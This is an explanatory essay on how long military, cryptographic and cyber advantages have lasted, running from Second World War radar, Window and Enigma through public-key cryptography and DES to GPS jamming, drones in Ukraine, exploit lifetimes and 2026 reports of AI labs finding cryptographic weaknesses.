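German submarines based in western France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. They surfaced at night to recharge their batteries. British aircraft with radar at a wavelength of 1.5 metres could find them but not see them well enough to attack. In June 1942 the RAF added a powerful searchlight, which the crew switched on about a mile from the target. By August the submarines were surfacing by day instead, and in September British aircraft sighted nearly forty in daylight.

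These figures come from *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay* (Lovell, 1945). Bernard Lovell, who worked at the laboratory that developed the radar, wrote the account in 1944. He records that the Germans quickly ended this success by fitting submarines with receivers that picked up the radar and gave them time to dive. The history website Ghost Bombers describes one submarine testing such a receiver in the bay and returning on 10 September, about three months after the searchlight's first use. A radio receiver and a simple aerial cancelled the whole British improvement, and sightings stayed low all winter.

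The British responded with a radar that used a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which the German receivers could not pick up. It depended on the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful short-wave pulses. A prototype produced 500 watts on 16 May 1940, and engineers raised the output to 25,000 watts within months, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024). By the autumn of 1942 the RAF was about to receive H2S, a magnetron radar for guiding bombers, and it diverted some sets to submarine hunting. The first patrol took off on 1 March 1943. In May, British aircraft made nearly 100 daylight sightings, because the submarines had again stopped surfacing at night. Lovell's account favours his own laboratory's work, and codebreaking, long-range aircraft and more escort ships also contributed to the German defeat in the Atlantic that month. But the sightings followed much the same pattern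 as in the previous summer, which makes his explanation of events in the bay persuasive.

Britain changed its radar's wavelength about six months after the German receivers appeared. The change would have taken far longer if Britain had started work on the magnetron only then. The interval between two moves measures how quickly a side can field a response, but much of the work on that response may have been done years earlier for another purpose.

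Germany learned of the new wavelength almost at once but was slow to act on it. Ghost Bombers recounts that in February 1943 the German navy reported that a captured British set worked at a wavelength far below 20 centimetres, the shortest its own receivers could detect. Yet for part of that summer the Germans wrongly suspected that British aircraft were homing on faint emissions from the warning receivers, and a prisoner's false story seemed to confirm it. By 12 August the navy had told crews to stop using the receivers. According to Lovell, the Germans did not use a receiver for 10-centimetre radar efficiently until September and October, six or seven months after the first patrol.

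The British had expected submarines to become able to detect their radar, and had prepared a new set that would still be useful when that happened. It had four times the power, which by itself increased the range by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and other improvements increased it further. The operator could also turn the power down as the aircraft approached. If he reduced it in proportion to *R*², where *R* is the distance to the submarine, the signal at the submarine stayed constant and gave its crew no sign that the aircraft was getting closer. The echo still grew stronger, as 1/*R*². Fitting the new sets was difficult, and the first did not reach squadrons until the end of January 1944. Lovell thought the delay did little harm only because the submarine crews had not recovered their confidence.

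### Why both sides held back foil

A strip of metal foil half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects the radar's signal, and a cloud of strips looks like a group of aircraft. The British called these strips Window. The German Würzburg radar, which directed guns, searchlights and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the strips used against it had to be about 27 centimetres long.

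Anyone who picked up a strip of Window could work out its purpose and copy it, so using it first would also give it to the enemy. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* says that both air forces had the idea and held back for this reason. Britain had the strips ready early in 1942. According to the history blog The History Man at Large (2011), Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, wanted to use them, but the head of its fighters objected that German bombers would soon drop them over British cities. The War Cabinet sided with the head of fighters. In Germany, according to O'Dell, trials in 1942 alarmed Göring so much that he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures.

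Whether it made sense to use the foil depended on whose bombers would gain more. By the spring of 1943 most German bombers were in Russia and many more British ones were flying to Germany. British engineers had also made their own radars less vulnerable. Secrecy had lost much of its value because Jones had found in December 1942 that the Germans already knew about the foil. The government still did not approve its use until 15 July 1943. Britain withheld a working countermeasure for about eighteen months, including at least seven after learning that the Germans knew about it.

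On the night of 24 July, bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped enough foil to look like a force of 11,000 aircraft on radar. Searchlights moved aimlessly and German controllers lost track of the raid. The RAF lost 12 of the 791 bombers it sent, or 1.5 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent on a similar raid a year earlier. Over the next three attacks on the city, the loss rate rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent, although thunderstorms caused some of the losses on the last one.

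The Germans began to recover by changing tactics. Controllers stopped guiding each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the foil was, since it marked the route of the whole force. Fighters then joined the stream of bombers and searched for targets by eye. On 17 August, 24 days after the first use of Window, the RAF lost about 7 per cent of the force it sent to Peenemünde, though a bright moon also helped the defenders.

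*Düppel considerations*, a web page named after the German word for the foil, summarises a wartime timetable in which German engineers demonstrated a modified Würzburg on 10 August 1943. It told aircraft from foil by the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that a moving object gives to an echo. An aircraft approaching at 100 metres a second shifts a 53-centimetre signal by 2*v*/*λ*, or nearly 380 hertz, while foil soon slows to the speed of the wind. The timetable also lists orders to work on countermeasures from October 1942, and a demonstration only 17 days after Hamburg would be hard to explain without earlier work, so Göring's ban cannot have been as complete as O'Dell suggests.

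By early 1944 most German night fighters had a new radar whose frequencies the existing foil, known as Window, did not affect. British losses averaged 6.3 per cent over Germany in January and reached 11.9 per cent in a raid on Nuremberg at the end of March. The foil still protected bombers from radar-directed guns. When strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers one night in March, guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. Window stopped being decisive within weeks but remained useful until the end of the war.

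### The gaps between moves

O'Dell also describes two British navigation aids. Gee, which came into use in March 1942, let a bomber's navigator fix his position from radio pulses sent from England. By August, German jamming had impaired it over occupied Europe. Oboe, which guided aircraft along a precise path and signalled when to release the bombs, entered service in December 1942. It lasted longer because only a few high-flying aircraft carried it, and the Germans did not recover a set until January 1944. Within a week of recovering one they were jamming Oboe, and the share of accurate bombing fell from 90 per cent to under 25. The British then moved Oboe to shorter wavelengths and kept the old signal as a decoy, which worked for more than six months.

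| New ability | First major use | Effective counter | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein beams | September 1940 | Jammers ready in August 1940 | 0 |
| X-Gerät marking of targets | November 1940 | January 1941, disputed by Price | 2 |
| Gee | March 1942 | August 1942 | 5 |
| Searchlight with 1.5-metre radar | June 1942 | September 1942 | 3 |
| Oboe | December 1942 | January 1944 | 13 |
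| 10-centimetre submarine-hunting radar | March 1943 | September or October 1943 | 6 to 7 |
| Window | July 1943 | Tactics in August 1943, new radar by early 1944 | 1 to 6 |

The median gap is three months if new tactics count as the counter to Window, and five months if only the new radar counts. The sample consists of famous episodes from a war in which both sides were spending heavily, so it is weak evidence about peacetime.

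Copying a radar took much longer than detecting one. German engineers obtained an H2S radar set, with its magnetron, from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam early in 1943. They built receivers to detect its signals that year, and night fighters used these from November to find British bombers. Germany's own 10-centimetre radar for night fighters reached a handful of aircraft only in the last months of the war, about two years after the crash. A radar is harder to build because it has to transmit a signal and process the echoes, while a receiver only has to detect a signal.

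### Guided bombs and the means to aim them

In May 1972 American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of sorties since 1965. One airman points a laser at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose steers it towards the reflected light. Cloud or smoke can block the laser, so defenders had a simple physical counter from the beginning. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that the American-led coalition dropped on Iraq in 1991, but about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion. By then the United States also had the JDAM, a kit of fins and electronics that uses GPS to steer an ordinary bomb to coordinates and needs no clear view of the target.

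The United States never had a monopoly on guided weapons. Egypt sank an Israeli destroyer with Soviet missiles in 1967, and in 1973 its infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with Soviet wire-guided missiles. The Israelis adapted within that three-week war by sending infantry and mortars with their tanks to force the missile operators to take cover. Armed groups obtained guided weapons later, usually from a state. Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with an anti-ship missile in 2006, and from late 2023 the Houthis of Yemen fired missiles and drones at merchant ships in the Red Sea.

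Acquiring guided weapons is much easier than locating targets for them. If a bomb typically lands within 5 metres of its coordinates but the coordinates are wrong by 50 metres, it will typically miss by about 50 metres, and a more accurate bomb would barely help. Moving targets are even harder to hit, since a truck travelling at 10 metres a second is six kilometres away after ten minutes. Iraq had French laser-guided missiles in 1991 but no working reconnaissance behind coalition lines, and it failed to notice an army moving west around its flank. The Houthis could find many of their targets partly because merchant ships broadcast their own positions.

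The sensors and networks gave the United States a longer advantage than the bombs did. The Soviet Union had laser-guided weapons within about a decade of Thanh Hoa. GPS was fully operational in 1995, but Russia did not restore full global coverage with its own satellite navigation system until 2011, and China did not complete its global system until 2020. Much of the US lead came from satellites, along with the people and software that turned their data into targets.

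### Satellite guidance in Ukraine

GPS signals are so weak at the ground that a ten-watt jammer ten kilometres away, with a clear line of sight, produces a signal more than 100,000 times stronger at the receiver. A weapon that loses the GPS signal can continue on its inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration, but its position error grows until it lands.

Ukraine received Excalibur, an American GPS-guided 155-millimetre artillery shell, in 2022. Russian jamming cut the share of shells hitting their targets from more than 50 per cent early in 2023 to below 10 per cent within several months, according to a confidential Ukrainian assessment that the Washington Post reported in May 2024. By then, the United States had already stopped sending the shells.

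A large fall in accuracy is well supported, but its exact size is not known. The trade publication TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* repeats the widely cited percentages from the same assessment, so it does not independently confirm them. The researchers had data on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, and relied on observers to see where they landed. They cautioned that the final success rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and observers missed many of the impacts. The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* adds some independent support, because its reporters saw one of two Ukrainian reports and spoke to artillery commanders who had stopped using the shells.

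The evidence for other weapons is thinner. The second report was that the GLSDB, a small glide bomb launched by a rocket, also did well at first and then became less effective. An unnamed Ukrainian military source told the Post that jamming had made rockets from the HIMARS launcher completely ineffective (summarised in Oliynyk, 2024, *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine*). The source's claim did not include a hit rate, however, and Ukraine went on using the rockets. Their warheads weigh about 90 kilograms, so a rocket can miss by several metres and still destroy many kinds of target.

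*Jamming JDAM*, a 2023 analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, found that jamming made the JDAM bomb less accurate but did not stop it from working. It explains that a receiver needs signals from at least four satellites and can often pick up more, so it can ignore everything from the direction of a jammer and use the rest. Several jammers in different places make this harder. The manufacturer issued a software patch, and Ukraine kept using the bomb. Excalibur crews mostly went back to other ammunition. Ukrainian forces also attacked jammers and radars, especially in Crimea, and then found it easier to hit targets there.

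Russia has the same problem with its own attack drones and glide bombs, and has responded by adding hardware. An antenna with *N* elements can cancel jamming signals from up to *N* − 1 directions. The antennas that Ukrainians have recovered from Russian wreckage had four elements at first, then eight, and sixteen by 2025.

### Drones, radio bands and cable

Small drones steered by live video became one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine in 2023. Most cost a few hundred dollars and, at first, used a few commercial radio bands. Once one side learned which bands the other was using, it built jammers for them, and drone makers moved to new bands or wrote software that hopped between frequencies. Ukrainian manufacturers and soldiers commonly say that a radio setting or software version works well for between two weeks and three months, though these are impressions and vary along the front.

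Ordinary procurement is too slow for a cycle this short. If a drone takes three months to order and deliver, and its frequency works for six weeks, it is obsolete when it arrives. Both armies therefore change radios and software in workshops near the front. Software speeds this up, because a crew can load a new version in minutes. But the enemy also has to find the new signal and build or retune jammers, much as engineers did in 1943. The German fighter force recovered from Window in only 24 days, without software.

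Developers have tried to escape this cycle with machine-vision guidance, which removes the need for a radio link over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is usually strongest. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers towards it. Footage from Russia's Lancet attack drone seemed to show automatic tracking in late 2023. Ukrainian firms were supplying similar modules for cheap drones in 2024, and both sides were using them in growing numbers by 2025. Neither side had the technique to itself for much more than a year. Smoke, camouflage and decoys can still confuse the guidance, and an enemy can use them without knowing how the program works.

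Fibre-optic cable is a simpler way to avoid jamming. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Egypt's missiles of 1973 used a wire in much the same way. Russian fibre-optic drones appeared at the front in the spring of 2024 and seriously damaged Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region the following winter. Ukraine had large numbers of its own by the spring or summer of 2025, about a year behind Russia, and by 2026 both sides used them routinely, with cables of 20 kilometres and more. The cable reduces the drone's payload and agility, and it can snag or break.

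In most of these cases, from Knickebein to Excalibur, a countermeasure ended the advantage, and copying came later or made little difference. The fibre-optic drone is a partial exception. Electronic warfare could not stop it, so Russia kept some advantage until Ukraine had built its own. In the meantime, the only protection was physical. Soldiers shot at the drones with shotguns, and engineers hung fishing nets on poles over the supply roads. Nets also work without modification against drones that use a new frequency or better vision software.

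## How long have advantages in cryptography lasted?

Codebreakers have kept their advantages for a few months to several years, depending mainly on whether the victims knew that the enemy was reading their messages. Unlike a radar operator who is being jammed, a general whose code has been broken doesn't notice, so he has no reason to respond.

A cipher scrambles a message using a method, which may be public, and a secret value called the key. Codebreakers try to read the message without the key. A sender who learns that codebreakers can read its messages can change the key, the procedure or the whole cipher, usually for far less than the codebreakers spent. In May 1927 British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets then moved their diplomats to one-time pads, which encrypt each message with its own random key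 as long as the message. Nobody can break such a cipher if its users follow the rules, and Britain lost most of its access to Soviet diplomatic messages.

### Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma machines. Each key press turned at least one of three wired wheels, or rotors, and sent a current through all of them, so the substitution changed with every letter. A plugboard also swapped pairs of letters. By the start of the Second World War, the army chose three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 60 arrangements and 26³ = 17,576 positions. It could connect ten pairs of letters on the plugboard in about 150 trillion ways. Together these gave about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, and the Germans changed the setting every day.

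Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the Enigma's rotors in December 1932, with the help of documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. German operators began each message by choosing three letters and typing them twice, so the first and fourth letters of the transmission were encipherments of the same letter. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could link these pairs into closed loops. The plugboard changed which letters appeared in the loops, but the loops' lengths depended only on the rotors. At the time there were only three rotors, which could be placed in six orders with 17,576 starting positions each, so the Poles could list all 105,456 cases in a card catalogue.

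In 1938 the Germans twice undid this work through routine precautions, without knowing that it existed. On 15 September they changed how operators chose the three letters, which made the catalogue useless. Within weeks the Poles had new methods, including a machine that tested rotor positions automatically. On 15 December the Germans issued two more rotors, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the new wiring but could not afford ten times as much equipment, so their six years of regularly reading Enigma ended.

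In July 1939 the Poles gave their methods to Britain and France, and by early 1940 the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading some Enigma messages. On 1 May 1940 the Germans stopped typing each message's three-letter setting twice, a repetition the Polish methods relied on. Bletchley was reading the German air force's messages again about three weeks later by exploiting operators' mistakes. Alan Turing had already designed a machine, the bombe, that relied on guessing part of a message's text instead of on the repeated letters.

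The German navy was more careful, choosing its rotors from a set of eight and hiding the message settings with separate tables. Bletchley could not read naval messages promptly until about June 1941, after British sailors had captured key lists and tables from German ships and a submarine. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic submarines began using a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of positions by 26. A search that had taken a bombe one day would take nearly four weeks, and Bletchley read almost none of these submarines' messages for more than ten months.

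The recovery began on 30 October 1942, when British sailors boarded a sinking submarine, U-559, in the eastern Mediterranean. Two of them drowned after getting its codebooks out. Submarines used one of the books for short weather reports, which they enciphered with the fourth rotor in a position that made the machine work like the older model. The existing bombes could therefore find the other three rotors' settings, leaving only 26 positions of the fourth to try. Bletchley was reading the messages again on 13 December. Apart from short interruptions, the Allies kept this access until the end of the war, 29 months later.

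Admiral Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his signals. His investigators always concluded that Enigma was safe and blamed spies or radar. One result was the false alarm over radar warning receivers in the summer of 1943. Each wrong explanation prolonged the Allied advantage because the German navy spent its effort countering other threats.

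### The British naval cipher

The German navy's codebreakers, known as the B-Dienst, had a similar success against Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies used for Atlantic convoys. A clerk looked up each word in a codebook, which turned it into a group of digits, and then added a number from a table of random numbers. When two clerks used the same part of the table, subtracting one message from the other removed the random number. If the original groups were *a* and *b*, and the table's number was *k*, then

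(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*

Traffic on the Allied convoy cipher was so heavy that messages often used the same part of the key, which helped the B-Dienst, Germany's naval codebreaking service, to read them. It was reading much of the cipher from early 1942 and up to 80 per cent of it by the end of that year, but it decrypted only about a tenth of the messages in time for submarines to act on them. For most of 1942, Germany could read Allied convoy messages while Britain could not read those of the German submarines in the Atlantic.

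Britain learned of the leak partly by decrypting orders to German submarines, which contained details that could only have come from Allied signals. It replaced the cipher on 10 June 1943, about sixteen months after the Germans had begun reading it in quantity. The change took time even though it required only new codebooks, because they had to reach hundreds of ships in three navies.

### Using a secret without losing it

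Britain limited what commanders could do with Enigma decrypts. Special units delivered them to a small number of senior officers, who were not to act on them unless the enemy could explain the action some other way. Before attacking supply ships bound for Rommel's army in North Africa, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft where the ships' crews would see it. Britain faced Green and Long's trade-off between revealing a capability and concealing it throughout the war, and every convoy it left alone to protect the source reduced the military benefit of the decrypts.

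In April 1943, American commanders risked exposing their codebreaking when they used a decrypted itinerary to shoot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Yamamoto, the head of Japan's fleet. They spread a story that coastal observers had seen the plane, and Japan did not conclude that its codes were unsafe. The British public did not learn the full importance of the Enigma work until 1974, long after the advantage was obsolete.

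### Public-key cryptography

Intelligence agencies have also kept mathematical methods secret. A rival cannot end that kind of advantage by changing a key, but it may do so by discovering the same method independently.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, so armed forces had to distribute huge quantities of keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he too thought this unavoidable until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only the recipient could do. Ellis realised that a message could be secure without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption.

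In January 1970 James Ellis proved that two people could, in principle, communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The recipient chooses a random number *k*, looks it up in an enormous table and sends the result, *x*. The sender uses *x* and a second table to encipher the message, and the recipient recovers it with *k* and a third. An eavesdropper who has all three tables still cannot work back from *x* to *k* if the first table is large and random enough. But nobody could build tables that large.

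Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical version in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends their product *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Suppose that *P* = 3 and *Q* = 11, so *N* = 33. The message 7 becomes the remainder of 7³³ divided by 33, which is 13. To reverse this, the recipient finds a number *P'* for which *P* × *P'* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *Q* − 1. Here *P'* is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, and the remainder of 13⁷ divided by 11 is 7. A similar calculation with *P* gives the remainder on division by 3, which is 1. The only number below 33 with both remainders is the original message, 7. An eavesdropper who knows only *N* has to find its factors, which is easy for 33 and extremely hard for a number hundreds of digits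 long.

In April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, three researchers at MIT, described essentially the same method that Cocks had found at GCHQ in 1973, and it became known as RSA. Ellis considers the differences between the two versions superficial. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November 1976. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. GCHQ revealed that work in December 1997. Cocks's work had stayed secret for 24 years, but Britain was the only country known to have his method for less than three and a half of them.

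GCHQ's discovery of public-key encryption seems to have brought Britain little military benefit. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics first but did not grasp its significance. People outside GCHQ put the idea to use.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The American advantage lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, IBM designed a cipher for messages between cash machines and banks, with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published the full algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who was on the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known since at least 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis.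 After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries.

The attack compares the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. DES repeatedly combines parts of the message with parts of the key, using an operation in which equal bits give 0 and unequal bits give 1. When the attacker combines the two versions in the same way, the key cancels out, just as the random numbers did for the B-Dienst, leaving the difference between the messages. This difference passes through small lookup tables called S-boxes. An S-box takes six bits and returns four, so 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference and 16 output differences are possible. If the output differences were evenly spread, each would occur twice, but Coppersmith gives an example in which one occurs eight times.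 An attacker can follow such frequent differences through the cipher's 16 rounds and work back to the key.

IBM chose its S-boxes so that no output difference would occur more than eight times out of 32, and arranged them so that an attack would have to get through many S-boxes at once. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir 1990) made the method public. It broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and was faster than trying every key for versions of up to 15 rounds, one short of the full cipher. Biham and Shamir's later attack on all 16 rounds required the victim's machine to encipher about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

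### Why the gaps were so long

| Method | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The method now called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | July 1990 | About 16 years |

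The third gap is uncertain because, according to Ellis, Williamson wrote up his idea long after he had it. The fourth is a minimum because Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first knew of the attack. The fourth gap would be 14 years if it were counted only to 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher.

Few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s. Ellis notes that professional cryptographers worked in closed communities because their results are most valuable when adversaries know least. Outsiders also didn't know there was a problem to solve. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, but the MIT team had its version ten months after Diffie and Hellman publicly raised the possibility. GCHQ also sold no public-key product that a rival could have taken apart.

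That last explanation does not work for DES, because anyone could inspect the cipher. Researchers deduced several of IBM's design rules from the published S-boxes, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. But a cipher that resists an attack well gives little hint of what the attack is. Outsiders found this one with the help of a weaker cipher, FEAL, which den Boer had attacked. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir credit FEAL with motivating the first version of their method.

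Sixteen years is four times as long as the American atomic monopoly and longer than the gap between the F-22 and China's J-20. Even an idea that costs nothing to copy can therefore stay exclusive longer than a weapon that took billions of dollars to develop, if nobody leaks the idea and few people are looking for it.

### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, although the ideas behind it were already public. In practice it let companies export mass-market software only with weak keys, typically of 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, took eight days to find the key to a message sent with the Netscape web browser. Americans could buy a version with 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to search.

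Anyone abroad could already get strong encryption free when the US government lifted most of its export restrictions on commercial encryption products in January 2000. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released PGP, an email encryption program that used RSA, in June 1991, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. US Customs investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

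U.S. export controls slowed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad, because most people there used whatever came with their American browser. That may have helped the NSA, but any government or criminal group that wanted strong encryption could get it. Software also continued to support the weak keys after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

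### The December 2026 findings

AI may be ending the conditions that kept earlier discoveries exclusive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had "separately found" mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said which standards the second, unpublished discovery affects, or whether it breaks them or only weakens their foundations. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ,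 calling the discovery new and valid.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption, in private talks that began in the summer. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused.

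According to the statement, both companies made their discoveries "in recent months". If they found the same weakness, which is not clear from the statement, neither had it to itself for long. If they found different ones, each may still be known only to the company that found it, but a rival would have several ways to gain much the same ability.

Two teams with similar tools and the same question are likely to succeed at about the same time. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how, in July 2026, an MIT student and a pair of professors in California submitted papers three hours apart that solved the same problem in quantum cryptography. Both teams had used the same new OpenAI model, and members of both had heard the problem posed that month. Discoveries that depend on a model's ability will tend to cluster around the date when models become good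 enough to make them.

That date may come later for a rival. Only a few companies have models this strong, so the number of teams able to make such a discovery may be nearly as small as it was in 1974. If ability is the bottleneck, a Chinese developer might need about as long as Chinese models usually trail American ones, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average. Theft could make it sooner, and a shortage of compute could make it later. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument supports the AI companies' wish to continue this research, and their statement cites it. But the GCHQ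 and RSA dates also support her argument.

Replacing the affected ciphers will probably take longer than rediscovering the weaknesses. The replacements are post-quantum ciphers, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies have until 2030 to protect their most important systems with new key-exchange methods, and until 2035 to finish the whole move. They also report an NSA warning that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later. A new cipher protects only what people send after adopting it, so if the weaknesses prove serious enough, a rival that finds them in 2028 could still read whatever it recorded in 2026.

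## How long do cyber tools keep working?

Before AI models became good at finding software flaws, a secret tool for breaking into computers lasted about seven years on average, although a quarter of such tools failed within about eighteen months. As with a broken cipher, a victim who discovers the tool can easily end the advantage. But owners must install the fix on every computer that runs the faulty program, and many do so late or never, so the tool can keep working for years after it is no longer secret.

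### From flaw to patch

Large programs contain mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider do things the programmers never intended. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per thousand lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. At those rates, a million lines of carefully reviewed code would contain 30 to 2,000 mistakes, though most would not threaten security.

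A security flaw is a zero-day for as long as the people who could fix it don't know about it. Whoever finds it can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In the RAND data, writing an exploit took a median of 22 days. Developers finished 71 per cent of the exploits within a month, but one took 955 days.

Every use of a cyber tool risks exposing it. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw behind it and work out how to recognise the tool before anyone can write and install a patch. Until then the attacker can reuse the tool, even on the same target, and a stealthier tool stays usable for longer.

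Writing a patch usually takes days or weeks, and installing it everywhere takes much longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often test patches first, in case they crash something, and that many patches require shutting systems down. Most cyberattacks therefore use flaws for which a patch already exists. Other attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw, so publishing one ends the original attacker's exclusive advantage and gives others a chance to attack computers that have not yet installed it.

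### Two measurements from before AI

Ablon and Bogart got their data from a private group, which they call BUSBY, that finds software flaws and builds exploits. The data cover more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them still unknown to the public when the data ended. The 127 exploits with reliable dates lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery (uncertainty range 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5.

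If an exploit's risk of failure were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter of exploits failed within about 2.0 years (6.9 × ln(4/3)) and a quarter lasted more than about 9.6 years (6.9 × ln 4). The second figure matches the data, but the first quarter failed sooner. The risk of failure seems to be highest early on, so an exploit that has survived its first year or two is more likely to keep working than a new one.

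Ablon and Bogart also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws. The median was 5.76 per cent of the stockpile in a year and 0.87 per cent in 90 days. A steady 5.76 per cent a year would give exploits an average life of about 17 years, longer than the average life they found. However, the yearly rate varied a great deal, and a median gives little weight to the few years in which outsiders found many flaws at once, so the average life is the safer guide.

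Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much more rediscovery. They examined 2,679 serious flaws reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of these, 12.7 per cent were rediscovered, meaning that a different person or organisation independently reported the flaw before the patch became public.

| Flaws | Found again within 3 months | Found again within a year |
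|---|---|---|
| RAND's private exploits | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two searchers found the same flaw, using flaws that people report to software makers, often for a reward. Many of these people search the same popular programs with similar automatic tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that professionals had kept secret. Those professionals, BUSBY's researchers, were looking for flaws they could turn into working exploits, and they sometimes used methods that the public searchers did not.

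Both methods probably miss some rediscoveries. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it. Herr and colleagues also could not count rediscoveries made after a patch came out, because nobody earns a reward for reporting a flaw that is already fixed. Their count therefore partly reflects how long each company took to write patches. The RAND figures come from one private group, and outsiders cannot check them.

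The RAND sample is the closer match for a state's secret tools, since governments buy from groups like BUSBY. Herr and colleagues were careful not to apply their rates to the NSA's stockpile, and removed an estimate of that kind that had appeared in an earlier version of their paper. But their results show the risk when many people search the same code with the same tools, which is closer to the situation AI is creating.

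### Who gains when weapons expire

In *A Matter of Time*, the political scientist Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons both in how long they can do harm and in how they lose that ability. He offers six propositions about why some cyberweapons last longer than others, based on the flaw a weapon exploits, the access it needs, its payload (the part that does the damage), and the characteristics of the attacker and defender.

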